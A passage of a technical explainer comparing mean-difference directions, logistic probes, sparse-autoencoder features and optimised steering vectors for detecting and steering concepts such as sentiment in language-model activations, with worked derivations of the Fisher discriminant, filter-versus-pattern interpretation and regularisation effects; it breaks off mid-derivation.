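# Mean-difference directions compared with trained probes, sparse-autoencoder features and optimised steering vectors

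## Directions in a model's activations: how they are found and used

A large language model turns text into long lists of numbers, alters those numbers in a series of steps, and converts the result into a prediction of the next word. Many properties of a text, such as whether a review is favourable or a statement is true, correspond at least roughly to a direction in the space of those numbers. Researchers look for such directions to find out what information about a text the model represents, to change what it writes, and to test what its output depends on. The method that takes the least computation is to average the numbers over texts that have the property and subtract the average over texts that lack it. Other methods train a classifier on the same numbers, learn a large dictionary of directions without labels, or use gradient descent to train a vector that changes the model's output.

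### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector of $d$ numbers. In the small version of GPT-2, $d$ is 768. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the vectors of the current token and the tokens before it, computes an update $u_\ell$, and adds the update to what was already there:

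$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + u_\ell .$$

This running sum is the *residual stream*, and its value at one token after one layer is an *activation*. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes the residual stream as the bottleneck through which earlier layers communicate with all later ones. That makes it a natural place to look for a concept or interfere with one.

A token's activation depends only on that token and the text before it. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) gives the example of the word "bar", whose activation has to be the same whether the sentence goes on to mention closing times or metal. So it matters which token's activation a researcher uses. In "I thought this movie was horrible", the activation at "movie" contains no information about "horrible".

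An activation is a point in a space of $d$ dimensions, and a direction in that space is a vector $v$. The dot product $v \cdot h$ measures how far the activation $h$ extends along $v$. According to the *linear representation hypothesis*, many concepts have a direction $v$ for which $v \cdot h$ is larger the more of the concept there is in the text, whatever else the text is about. Jørgensen and Hansen note that some researchers contest this hypothesis. They also describe the related superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model represents so many concepts that their directions cannot all be at right angles to each other. If so, moving an activation along the direction for sentiment also moves it slightly along the directions for other concepts.

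*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) uses a template for very short film reviews, filled with either favourable words ("incredible", "enjoyed") or unfavourable ones ("horrible", "hated"). The template ends just where the model has to supply a verdict on the film. The search for any of the four kinds of direction can start from texts like these.

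### The mean difference

Put the activations from positive reviews in a set $P$ and those from negative reviews in a set $N$. The mean difference is

$$v_{\text{MD}} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{h\in P} h \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{h\in N} h .$$

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, the first tracking a review's sentiment and the second its length. Two positive reviews give (3, 1) and (5, 3), and two negative ones give (0, 1) and (2, 3). The averages are (4, 2) and (1, 2), so the mean difference is (3, 0). Length cancels because each positive review has a negative partner of the same length. Two texts that are alike except for the concept form a *contrast pair*. Choosing texts in pairs helps keep other differences out of the vector. If the positive reviews had been longer than the negative ones, the vector would have included length as well as sentiment. Once the texts are chosen, the calculation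 can ignore the pairing, because the average of the differences within pairs equals the difference between the averages.

The method goes by several names. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, call it DiffMean. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, call it CAA when they use it for steering, and Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, speak of a mass-mean direction. Given the same activations, the three names mean the same direction up to scale. (The mass-mean *probe* has a second version, for classification, which multiplies the mean difference by an inverse covariance matrix. That gives the discriminant direction, which is in general a different one.)

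Studies rarely use the same activations, though. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (Khan, Ather and colleagues, 2026) averages them over a whole text before comparing classes, while others take them from a single token. The layers and the pairing also vary.

| Study | Model and layer | Token | Texts with and without the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panickssery and colleagues | Llama 2 Chat 7B and 13B, after a sweep over all layers | The answer letter, A or B | Same question, opposite answer letter |
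| Marks and Tegmark | LLaMA-2-13B, layer 15 | The punctuation that ends the statement | Two labelled sets of statements |
| Tigges and colleagues | GPT-2 and Pythia models, each layer in turn | The adjective | Same template, favourable or unfavourable words |
| Wu and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B, layers 10 and 20; Gemma-2-9B, layers 20 and 31 | Every token | Responses to separately sampled instructions |
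| Khan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-0.5B, layer 14; Qwen2.5-3B, layer 18 | Average over the text | Two labelled sets of texts |

Methods closely related to CAA can take the activation from a different token. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026), for example, uses the position just before the answer. The earlier *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) uses a single pair of prompts, such as one expressing love and one expressing hate. Panickssery and colleagues average over hundreds of pairs to reduce the noise in the vector.

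Computing a mean-difference direction requires either one label per text or a set of contrast pairs, plus one forward pass of the model over each text. It requires no training, and Panickssery and colleagues report that generating a vector takes under five minutes on a single GPU. The formula has nothing to tune, but someone still has to choose the layer and the token.

### The logistic probe

A logistic probe is a classifier that takes an activation and returns the probability that the concept is present:

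$$p(h) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h + b)}} .$$

Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ to minimise the cross-entropy loss over $n$ labelled examples, where $y_i$ is 1 for a positive review and 0 for a negative one:

$$L(w,b) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\,y_i\log p(h_i) + (1-y_i)\log\big(1-p(h_i)\big)\Big].$$

The loss is small when the probe gives the right label a high probability, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The weight vector $w$ is the probe's direction.

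If gradient descent on the probe starts from $w=0$ and $b=0$, with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, its first step moves $w$ exactly along the mean difference, because every example then has equal weight. Later steps give more weight to reviews that the probe still misclassifies or only just gets right, which can turn $w$ away from the mean difference.

A probe needs the same labels and forward passes as the mean difference. Fitting it is then a small optimisation problem on stored activations and doesn't involve the language model. With thousands of dimensions and a few hundred reviews, many weight vectors separate the training data perfectly, so researchers usually add a penalty on the size of $w$, whose strength they have to tune. Khan and colleagues choose the strength on validation data from seven values between 0.001 and 1,000. They also standardise each input before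 fitting. A researcher who standardises raw activations and wants to steer with the probe has to divide each weight by the standard deviation of its input to recover a direction in the original space.

### The sparse-autoencoder feature

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much smaller network that learns to rebuild the model's activations out of a few entries from a large dictionary. It has two halves:

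$$f(h) = \phi(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}f(h) + b_{\text{dec}} .$$

The encoder turns an activation into a long list $f(h)$ of non-negative numbers, one for each dictionary entry. The decoder multiplies each number by that entry's own vector, a column $d_j$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and adds up the results. In the version that Lieberum and colleagues use, the function $\phi$ sets to zero every number below a learned threshold, and training minimises

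$$\|h-\hat h\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|f(h)\|_0 .$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second counts the non-zero entries, so a larger $\lambda$ makes the autoencoder reconstruct each activation with fewer of them. Earlier autoencoders penalised the sum of the entries, which is easier to optimise than a count.

A feature therefore has two vectors. The encoder's weights detect it, and the decoder's column $d_j$ is what it adds to the activation. Jørgensen and Hansen argue that the decoder column is the better candidate for the concept's representation, since weights tuned for detection may also reflect other signals. Steering normally uses $d_j$. For film reviews, one would run the texts through the model and the encoder and look for an entry that is active on the favourable ones. Because entries cannot be negative, a single feature cannot run from "horrible" to "incredible" as the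 mean difference does, so unfavourable reviews need another entry.

Training a sparse autoencoder requires no labels, but finding the right entry in its dictionary requires extra information. This can come from descriptions that another language model writes after looking at the texts on which each entry is active. It can also come from a labelled data set. In one variant, Wu and colleagues score every entry on their training examples and keep the one that best separates the labelled classes.

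Training a suite of sparse autoencoders takes far more computation than finding a mean-difference direction. For Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues trained more than 400 autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models on 4 to 16 billion tokens each. They stored about 20 pebibytes of activations and used over a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3. Google DeepMind (2025) reports roughly 110 petabytes of stored data for the successor suite. On a smaller scale, *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports training thirty autoencoders for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 in about 17 hours on two GPUs. Most users avoid this work by downloading a trained autoencoder, if one exists for their model and layer. Anyone who trains their own must choose the dictionary size (from about 16,000 to a million entries in Gemma Scope) and the sparsity. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues,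 2025) makes the sparsity easier to set by adding a penalty that pulls the number of active entries towards a chosen target.

### The optimised steering vector

The mean difference, the probe and the usual autoencoder all work from activations alone. An optimised steering vector starts from the output. Take a prompt $x$ and a continuation $y$ that the model ought to produce, such as a favourable verdict on the film. Add an unknown vector $v$ to the activations at some layer and look for the $v$ that makes the continuation most probable:

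$$v^{*} = \arg\min_{v}\; -\sum_{t}\log p\big(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, x;\; h \leftarrow h+v\big).$$

This is the ordinary language-modelling loss, but the model's weights stay frozen and only the $d$ numbers in $v$ change. Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, gave an early version for GPT-2. They started from a random vector, ran the model on the target with the vector added, propagated the error back through the frozen layers, updated the vector and repeated. Each vector encoded one sentence. To get a direction for sentiment, they took the difference between the average vectors for 100 positive and 100 negative sentences from Yelp reviews. This is a mean difference over optimised vectors instead of activations. Wu and colleagues instead train a single vector for each concept on many responses that express it.

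The method requires examples of the wanted output but, in its basic form, no negative examples. Each training step requires a forward and a backward pass through the model, or at least through the layers above the vector, so the method takes more memory and time than computing a mean difference, though far less than training a new autoencoder. The learning rate, the number of steps, the layer and any limit on the vector's length all need tuning. The loss does not require $v^{*}$ to resemble anything that ordinary text produces in the model.

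### Detecting with a direction

To detect a concept, compute the score $s = v\cdot h$ for each activation and, where a text has many tokens, combine the scores, for instance by taking the highest. For an SAE feature the score is the encoder's output. The usual measure of success is *AUROC*, the chance that a random example with the concept scores above a random one without it, with ties counting half:

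$$\text{AUROC} = P(s^{+} > s^{-}) + \tfrac12 P(s^{+} = s^{-}).$$

If two positive reviews score 5 and 1, and two negative ones score 2 and 0, the positive review scores higher in three of the four positive-negative pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so the length of $v$ and the threshold do not affect it.

A high AUROC shows that a linear rule can read the information from that layer's activations, but not that the model uses it. Sentiment, for example, may be encoded because it correlates with something else, and the later layers may ignore it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) shows this with synthetic tasks in which networks encode properties they do not need. Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, add that the geometry of a probe's weights cannot show whether the model uses the information either,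 and that finding out requires intervening in the model.

### Steering with a direction

Steering is one such intervention. While the model runs, one replaces each chosen activation by

$$h' = h + \alpha v ,$$

where $\alpha$ is the *steering strength*. A positive value adds the concept and a negative value takes it away. In the two-number example, adding the mean difference (3, 0) once to the negative review at (0, 1) carries it to (3, 1), which is where its positive partner lies.

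The size of the push is $\alpha$ times the length of $v$, and papers set it in different ways. Panickssery and colleagues multiply the raw mean difference by small numbers such as 2 or −2. Khan and colleagues scale every direction so that the push is 1, 2.5 or 5 per cent of the length of the activation it is added to. Wu and colleagues multiply a tunable factor by the largest score the concept reaches on their detection data. Jørgensen and Hansen clamp an SAE feature to a fixed value $\alpha$, which amounts to adding $(\alpha - f_j(h))\,d_j$, so the push is smaller where the feature is already active. The same strength value is therefore not comparable across papers, and a fair comparison requires tuning the strength separately for each method.

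A comparison of steering methods also has to count *side effects*, meaning any change that steering causes other than the intended one. The text may lose fluency or repeat itself, or the model may stop following the instruction or answer unrelated questions differently. Side effects generally grow with steering strength, so a method that gets more of the concept into the text but produces broken sentences is not clearly better.

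If steering along a direction produces a behaviour, the direction is sufficient to cause that behaviour in that context, but the model may not ordinarily produce it in the same way. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes interventions that work by activating a dormant pathway, which has no influence on the output when the model runs undisturbed. *Causal faithfulness* is a stricter standard, which requires that changing activations along the direction affects behaviour as changing the concept itself would. For example, steering a film review along a faithful sentiment direction would change the verdict from "terrible" to "great" without changing the plot summary. Failed steering is also hard to interpret, because the layer or the strength may be at fault rather than the direction.

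### Ablating a direction

Ablation removes the component of the activation along $v$ and leaves the rest:

$$h' = h - \frac{v\cdot h}{\|v\|^2}\,v .$$

Zero is not always a neutral value. In the two-number example, ablation turns the positive review at (3, 1) into (0, 1), which is its negative partner. For this reason, some researchers set the component to its average over a data set instead of to zero. The average here is 2.5.

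If the model can no longer give the right verdict on a film after the ablation, then something along that direction was necessary for the task on the texts tested. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) cautions that showing a component is necessary does not show what information it carries or why the model needs it. Removing any large part of an activation may also harm performance, so a drop in performance means little without a comparison. Khan and colleagues remove several directions at once and compare the drop with that from removing random directions. They adjust the amount removed so that both removals change the activations by about the same amount. If ablation has no effect, the model may still hold the same information along other directions, or at tokens and layers that the ablation did not touch.

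## Why the best classifier and the best push point in different directions

A direction needs different properties for detecting a concept than for steering with it. A detector has to give positive and negative texts scores that overlap as little as possible, so it matters how widely the scores spread within each group. Steering has to change what the later layers compute, which doesn't depend directly on the spread of the training texts. A good classifier corrects for spread, which the mean difference ignores, so its weight vector differs in direction from the mean difference, often by a large angle.

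### The discriminant direction

Here $\delta$ is the mean difference and $\Sigma$ is the *within-class covariance*, a $d\times d$ matrix that describes how activations vary among texts with the same label. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the individual coordinates, and each off-diagonal entry, in row $i$ and column $j$, measures how much coordinates $i$ and $j$ vary together. We assume for now that $\Sigma$ is invertible and the same for both classes.

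If every text gets the score $w\cdot h$, the average scores of the two classes lie $w\cdot\delta$ apart, and the scores within each class have variance $w^\top\Sigma w$. Doubling $w$ doubles the gap, but it doubles the standard deviation too. What counts is therefore the ratio

$$J(w)=\frac{w\cdot\delta}{\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w}} .$$

To find the $w$ with the largest ratio, substitute $u=\Sigma^{1/2}w$, where $\Sigma^{1/2}$ is the symmetric positive-definite matrix whose square is $\Sigma$. The denominator becomes the length of $u$, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

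$$J(w)=\frac{u\cdot\Sigma^{-1/2}\delta}{\|u\|}\;\le\;\|\Sigma^{-1/2}\delta\|=\sqrt{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta},$$

with equality exactly when $u$ is a positive multiple of $\Sigma^{-1/2}\delta$. In terms of $w$, the best direction is

$$w_{\text{disc}}=\Sigma^{-1}\delta .$$

This is the *discriminant direction*, also known as the Fisher discriminant. It maximises the gap between the class averages, $w\cdot\delta$, for a fixed spread of the scores. The mean difference maximises the same gap among all $w$ of length 1, as *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) points out.

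More follows if both classes have a Gaussian distribution with covariance $\Sigma$. The logarithm of the ratio of their densities is then

$$\log\frac{p_1(h)}{p_0(h)}=\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}h+\text{constant},$$

because the quadratic term $h^\top\Sigma^{-1}h$ is the same for both classes and cancels. The discriminant score thus ranks texts by how strongly the activation favours the positive class, and no other score, linear or not, has a higher AUROC. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a text is positive is a logistic function of this same score plus an offset, which is exactly the form of a logistic probe. With unlimited data from such classes, a logistic probe without a penalty has the discriminant as its weight vector.

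The AUROC of any direction has a simple formula in this setting. The score of a random positive text minus that of a random negative one is Gaussian, with mean $w\cdot\delta$ and variance $2w^\top\Sigma w$. So

$$\text{AUROC}(w)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{J(w)}{\sqrt2}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the distribution function of the standard normal. If the two classes have different covariances, the best boundary between them is generally curved, and $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ with the average covariance is only a good linear compromise.

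### How a classifier cancels nuisance variation

Take film reviews with two-number activations once more, but let the length of a review raise both numbers:

$$h_1=\pm1+n+e_1,\qquad h_2=n+e_2 .$$

The sign is plus for a favourable review and minus for an unfavourable one. The term $n$ is the effect of length, with variance 2, and $e_1$ and $e_2$ are separate noise terms with variance 0.25 each. All three have mean zero and are independent of each other and of sentiment. Then

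$$\delta=\begin{pmatrix}2\\0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}2.25&2\\2&2.25\end{pmatrix}.$$

On its own the second coordinate is useless for detecting sentiment, since both classes have the same distribution of it. But it is a fairly clean measurement of length, and length accounts for most of the variation that obscures sentiment in the first coordinate. A classifier can therefore subtract some multiple $c$ of the second coordinate from the first. The class averages stay 2 apart, and the variance within each class becomes

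$$2(1-c)^2+0.25\,(1+c^2).$$

This is smallest at $c=8/9$, where the variance is 0.47 instead of the original 2.25. Subtracting the whole second coordinate would remove length completely but would bring in more of the noise $e_2$. The weight vector is $(1,-8/9)$, which is proportional to $(2.25,-2)$. The matrix formula gives the same direction:

$$\Sigma^{-1}\delta=\frac{1}{1.0625}\begin{pmatrix}2.25&-2\\-2&2.25\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2\\0\end{pmatrix}\approx\begin{pmatrix}4.24\\-3.76\end{pmatrix}\propto\begin{pmatrix}2.25\\-2\end{pmatrix}.$$

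The cosine of the angle between the discriminant and the mean difference is $2.25/\sqrt{2.25^2+2^2}\approx0.747$, so the two directions are about 42 degrees apart. For Gaussian noise, $J$ is 2.91 along the discriminant, which gives an AUROC of $\Phi(2.06)\approx0.98$, and 1.33 along the mean difference, which gives an AUROC of $\Phi(0.94)\approx0.83$.

Suppose we steer with the same two directions, and the model's verdict on the film depends only on the first coordinate. A push of length 1 along the mean difference raises that coordinate by 1, while the same push along the discriminant raises it by only 0.747. The discriminant push also lowers the second coordinate by 0.66, so later layers might treat the review as shorter than it is. The discriminant's negative weight on the second coordinate removes variation due to length from a score, but steering doesn't remove that variation because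 it moves every review by the same amount, leaving long and short reviews as far apart as before.

### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists met this problem before language-model researchers did. They train classifiers on brain recordings and can mistake the weights for a map of where the brain processes something. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, illustrate the error with a simulated two-channel recording. The class averages are $(1.5,0)$ and $(-1.5,0)$, so only the first channel carries information about the class. Because the noise in the two channels is correlated, the best weight vector is proportional to $(1,2)$, which puts twice as much weight on the uninformative channel. That channel has a correlation of only 0.04 with the class label, yet using it raises the correlation between score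 and label from 0.83 to 0.92. They warn that a surgeon who used such weights to decide where to cut might remove the wrong tissue.

Their remedy is to distinguish two vectors. A *pattern* $a$ describes how a signal $s$ enters the data, and a *filter* $w$ extracts an estimate of the signal from the data:

$$h=a\,s+\varepsilon,\qquad \hat s=w\cdot h .$$

A filter has to amplify the signal and suppress everything else. The pattern itself is the best vector for amplifying the signal, but to suppress noise, the filter has to be as close to perpendicular as possible to the strongest noise directions. In the film-review example, length enters the activations along $(1,1)$. The mean difference is 45 degrees from that direction, and the discriminant is about 87 degrees from it.

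Haufe and colleagues prove that each filter has exactly one matching pattern if the leftover noise $\varepsilon$ is uncorrelated with the extracted signal. For a single filter it is

$$a=\frac{\Sigma_h w}{w^\top\Sigma_h w},$$

where $\Sigma_h$ is the covariance of all activations, positive and negative together. Each entry of $a$ is the slope one gets by regressing that coordinate on the score.

Applying the formula to the discriminant returns the mean difference. If a share $\pi$ of the texts is positive, the total covariance is the within-class covariance plus a term for the distance between the classes, $\Sigma_h=\Sigma+\pi(1-\pi)\,\delta\delta^\top$. Hence

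$$\Sigma_h\Sigma^{-1}\delta=\delta+\pi(1-\pi)\,\delta\,(\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta)=\big[1+\pi(1-\pi)\,\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta\big]\,\delta .$$

The factor in brackets, which Sadeghi and Becker give, is a plain number and changes only the length. With equal classes in the film-review example,

$$\begin{pmatrix}3.25&2\\2&2.25\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2.25\\-2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3.31\\0\end{pmatrix},$$

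and the weight on length has vanished. The identity also shows that $\Sigma_h^{-1}\delta$ and $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ are parallel, so it makes no difference to the direction whether one computes the discriminant with the total or the within-class covariance.

A second argument leads to the same conclusion. A classifier predicts the label from the activation, but one can also predict the activation from the label and choose the vector that minimises the squared error. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) uses this method to find concept directions in neural networks and shows that, for binary labels, the resulting vector is the difference between the class averages. It lists robustness to noise as one advantage of these vectors over classifier weights.

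This multiplication recovers the mean difference exactly only for an unpenalised discriminant. Haufe and colleagues find that a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on the squared length of the weights changes the pattern to $\Sigma_h(\Sigma_h+\lambda I)^{-1}\delta$. As the penalty grows, the filter approaches the mean difference, and multiplying it by the covariance then turns it away again. In the film-review example, the product would point along $(3.25,2)$, about 32 degrees from the mean difference and on the opposite side of it from the discriminant.

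Brain recordings allow a physical test of whether patterns are more meaningful than filters, because the electrical field of a small source in the brain reaches the scalp in a known way. Haufe and colleagues took five components of resting brain activity and fitted a single source to each component's pattern and to its filter. The fitted sources reproduced the patterns with correlations of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.27 to 0.56 for the filters. No comparable law exists for language models. Treating an activation as a pattern times a signal plus noise is an assumption, and experiments are needed to show whether later layers respond to movement along the pattern.

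A pattern also includes anything correlated with the concept in the data. For example, the mean difference can include length when the reviews are unpaired. Even a slight correlation can distort the pattern when the unwanted signal is large. Haufe and colleagues note that in electrical recordings, a strong artefact weakly correlated with the label can produce higher values in the pattern than the brain signal does. Sadeghi and Becker report something similar in Gemma 3 12B, where a large component of the mean difference contributes to neither detection nor steering. A classifier would give this component little weight because its variance is large.

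The two kinds of vector also behave differently when the units change. Suppose we multiply the second coordinate of every activation by 10. A push $(a,b)$ becomes $(a,10b)$, but a weight vector $(a,b)$ must become $(a,b/10)$ to give the same scores. The mean difference is still $(2,0)$, while the discriminant is now proportional to $(2.25,-0.2)$, only 5 degrees away, and its AUROC is still 0.98. The angle between a probe and a mean difference therefore depends partly on the coordinates the model happens to use for its activations. Sadeghi and Becker apply the same rule to transfer directions between models. They multiply a steering direction by the linear map from the first model to the second, and a probe by the transpose of the map from the second to the first.

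### When the two directions coincide

The discriminant is parallel to the mean difference $\delta$ exactly when $\delta$ is an eigenvector of the within-class covariance $\Sigma$, meaning that $\Sigma\delta=c\,\delta$ for some number $c$. In the simplest case, the variation within each class is equally large in all directions, so $\Sigma$ is a multiple of the identity matrix.

Haufe and colleagues name uncorrelated channels as the condition for reading filter weights as patterns. For a single direction, that condition is neither sufficient nor necessary for the discriminant and the mean difference to point the same way. If the coordinates are uncorrelated with variances 1 and 4 and the mean difference is $(1,1)$, the discriminant is $(1,0.25)$, which is 31 degrees away. The coordinates in the film-review example are strongly correlated, but if the mean difference there were $(2,2)$ instead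 of $(2,0)$, the two directions would coincide, with an AUROC of about 0.83. Sentiment and length would then shift the activations along the same line, so a classifier would have no separate measurement of length to subtract.

The angle between the two is always less than 90 degrees, because $\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ is positive. How close it can come to 90 depends on how unequal the variances are. Let $\kappa$ be the largest variance along any direction divided by the smallest. By the Kantorovich inequality,

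$$\cos\theta\;\ge\;\frac{2\sqrt\kappa}{1+\kappa}.$$

In the example, $\kappa=4.25/0.25=17$, so the two directions can be up to 63 degrees apart. With a ratio of 10,000, they can be up to 89 degrees apart. For truthfulness and sentiment in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, Sadeghi and Becker measured cosines of 0.25 to 0.46 (angles of about 76 to 63 degrees) between the mean difference and a regularised version of the discriminant.

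### Fewer examples than dimensions

They used a regularised version because the plain discriminant could not be computed from their data. A covariance matrix for 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million distinct entries, while the mean difference has 4,096. With $n$ texts in two classes, the deviations from the class averages span at most $n-2$ dimensions. The estimated variance is zero in every other direction, so if $n$ is smaller than $d$, the estimate $\hat\Sigma$ has no inverse, which the plain discriminant requires.

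The usual repair is to add the same amount of variance in every direction:

$$w_\lambda=(\hat\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}\delta .$$

When $\lambda$ is very large, the added term dominates and $w_\lambda$ points along the mean difference. Lowering $\lambda$ strengthens the correction for covariance. Sadeghi and Becker express $\lambda$ as a multiple of $\tau$, the average within-class variance per dimension, because raw values don't carry over between models. In their Llama model $\tau$ is about 0.01, while in Gemma it is 4,000 to 7,000. In the film-review example $\tau$ is 2.25, and setting $\lambda=\tau$ gives the direction $(4.5,-2)$, which lies 24 degrees from the mean difference and has an AUROC of 0.93. If the verdict depends only on the first coordinate, a push along this direction has 91 per cent of the effect of a push of the same length along the mean difference.

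When $\hat\Sigma$ has no inverse and part of the mean difference is perpendicular to every training text's deviation from its class mean, the direction of $w_\lambda$ approaches the direction of that part, not the discriminant, as $\lambda$ approaches zero. Along this direction, all positive training texts have one score and all negative ones another. The four reviews that first illustrated the mean difference, positive at (3, 1) and (5, 3) and negative at (0, 1) and (2, 3), are an example. Within each class the reviews differ only along $(1,1)$. Removing that component from the mean difference (3, 0) leaves $(1.5,-1.5)$, and along $(1,-1)$ both positive reviews score 2 and both negative ones −1. This direction separates the training data perfectly, but four reviews are poor evidence that other reviews will vary along the same line.

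A logistic probe runs into a related difficulty. If some plane separates the positive training texts from the negative ones, the logistic loss has no minimum. Any weight vector that separates the classes will have a lower loss when it is longer, so the weights grow for as long as training continues. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that the direction of the weights nevertheless settles. With labels $y_i=\pm1$ and a small enough step size, the weights after $t$ steps of gradient descent are

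$$w(t)=\hat w\log t+\rho(t),\qquad \hat w=\arg\min_w\|w\|^2\ \text{ subject to }\ y_i\,w\cdot h_i\ge1\ \text{ for all } i .$$

The remainder $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost all data sets, so the first term eventually determines the direction. The vector $\hat w$ is the *maximum-margin direction*, which leaves the widest possible gap between the boundary and the texts closest to it.

This happens because, once a text is on the right side, its contribution to the gradient of the loss falls off roughly as $e^{-m}$, where $m=y_i\,w\cdot h_i$. As the classifier's weights grow, the contributions of all but the texts closest to the boundary become negligible by comparison. The mean difference counts every text in a class equally. For a classifier with a freely chosen offset, the maximum-margin direction joins the two nearest points of the classes' convex hulls (a class's convex hull is the smallest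 convex region that contains all its texts), whereas the mean difference joins the classes' averages. With the four reviews, the hulls are two parallel line segments, and the shortest connection between them runs along $(1,-1)$, 45 degrees from the mean difference. The gap between the classes is 2.12 along this direction and 1 along the mean difference.

Real probes rarely reach this limit. Soudry and colleagues show that the distance from the maximum-margin direction typically shrinks only as $1/\log t$, while the loss falls as $1/t$. Halving the distance requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. The direction can therefore still be turning when the loss is tiny. When the classes are balanced, the first step from zero points along the mean difference, so the number of steps affects how far the finished probe is from that direction. The theorem applies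 only to plain gradient descent. Adaptive optimisers such as Adam can lead to a different limit, and treating the offset as one more weight gives a slightly different margin problem.

A penalty on the size of the weights has a similar influence. As the penalty approaches zero, the solution tends to the same maximum-margin direction, by an earlier result that Soudry and colleagues cite. With a fixed penalty it generally does not. At the other extreme, a very strong penalty leads back to the mean difference. The solution with penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$ satisfies $w=-\nabla_w L/\lambda$. As $\lambda$ grows, $w$ shrinks towards zero, the probe predicts the same probability $\pi$ for every text, and the gradient becomes

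$$\nabla_w L=\frac1n\sum_i(\pi-y_i)\,h_i=-\pi(1-\pi)\,\delta ,$$

with $y_i$ now 0 or 1. So when a researcher tunes the penalty on validation data, as Khan and colleagues do, the choice also settles roughly how far the probe turns away from the mean difference. "The direction of a logistic probe" means little unless one knows the penalty and the training procedure.

### The mean difference as the best constant shift

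So far the case for the mean difference as a push has rested on an assumption about what the model responds to. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, offer a more general argument. Let $(h_+,h_-)$ be the activations of a contrast pair. Adding $v$ to the negative activation should bring it as close as possible to its positive partner, so they choose $v$ to minimise the average squared error

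$$\mathcal L(v)=\mathbb E\,\|h_+-(h_-+v)\|^2 .$$

Their Theorem 3.1 gives the mean difference, $v=\mathbb E[h_+-h_-]$, as the minimiser for any distribution of pairs. To prove it, write $D=h_+-h_-$, whose mean is $\delta$, and split $D-v$ into $(D-\delta)+(\delta-v)$. Expanding the square gives

$$\mathcal L(v)=\mathbb E\|D-\delta\|^2+2(\delta-v)\cdot\mathbb E[D-\delta]+\|\delta-v\|^2=\mathbb E\|D-\delta\|^2+\|\delta-v\|^2,$$

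since $\mathbb E[D-\delta]=0$. The first term does not depend on $v$, and the second is zero only at $v=\delta$. Im and Li reach the same result by setting the gradient to zero. They assume only finite means, but the pair differences also need finite variances, or the error is infinite for every $v$.

The term $\mathbb E\|D-\delta\|^2$ is the error that no constant shift can remove, and it depends on the pairing even though $\delta$ does not. If the film reviews in the example are paired at random, this error is $2\times(2.25+2.25)=9$, so the best shift lowers the total only from 13 to 9. If the reviews in each pair have the same length, $n$ cancels and the best shift lowers the total from 5 to 1. The steering vector is $(2,0)$ in both cases, but it describes the change within a pair much better in the second. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) measures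 the average cosine between the individual pair differences and their mean, and finds that it predicts how well steering works on a data set. It attributes unreliable steering mainly to pair differences that vary in direction, rather than in magnitude.

The theorem's minimiser stays the same if we replace the squared length with any other quadratic measure of error, $(D-v)^\top M(D-v)$ with a positive-definite $M$. The unsquared distance instead gives the geometric median of the pair differences, which is less sensitive to outliers. The mean difference $\delta$ is also the only vector whose addition moves the average of every linear function $r\cdot h$ over the negative texts exactly to its average over the positive ones. That is a good reason to steer with $\delta$ when nobody knows which function the later layers compute.

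But the objective does not include the model's output. A coordinate counts more the more the two classes differ on it, whether later layers ignore it or use it to decide the answer. Im and Li point out that the smallest average error does not guarantee a good result for every text, and that the objective does not account for texts that are already positive, which the same push may carry too far. The mean difference did best on most of the behaviours in their experiments, but the theorem does not depend on that result.

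The theorem also compares vectors of any length, whereas steering experiments usually set the strength separately and compare directions at equal length. A push meant to change only one function of the activation does not need to reproduce the whole difference between the classes, because any part that does not affect that function is wasted.

### Readouts and costs

Which push is best then depends on two things, what the model responds to and what counts as a side effect. The derivation that follows is an illustration, not a published result. Suppose that adding $v$ changes the outcome of interest, such as the log-odds of "great" over "terrible", by $r\cdot v$. For small pushes this holds approximately, and $r$, the *readout*, is the gradient of the outcome with respect to the activation. Suppose also that the side effects amount to $v^\top Mv$ for some symmetric positive-definite matrix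 $M$. The task is to maximise

$$r\cdot v\quad\text{subject to}\quad v^\top Mv=c .$$

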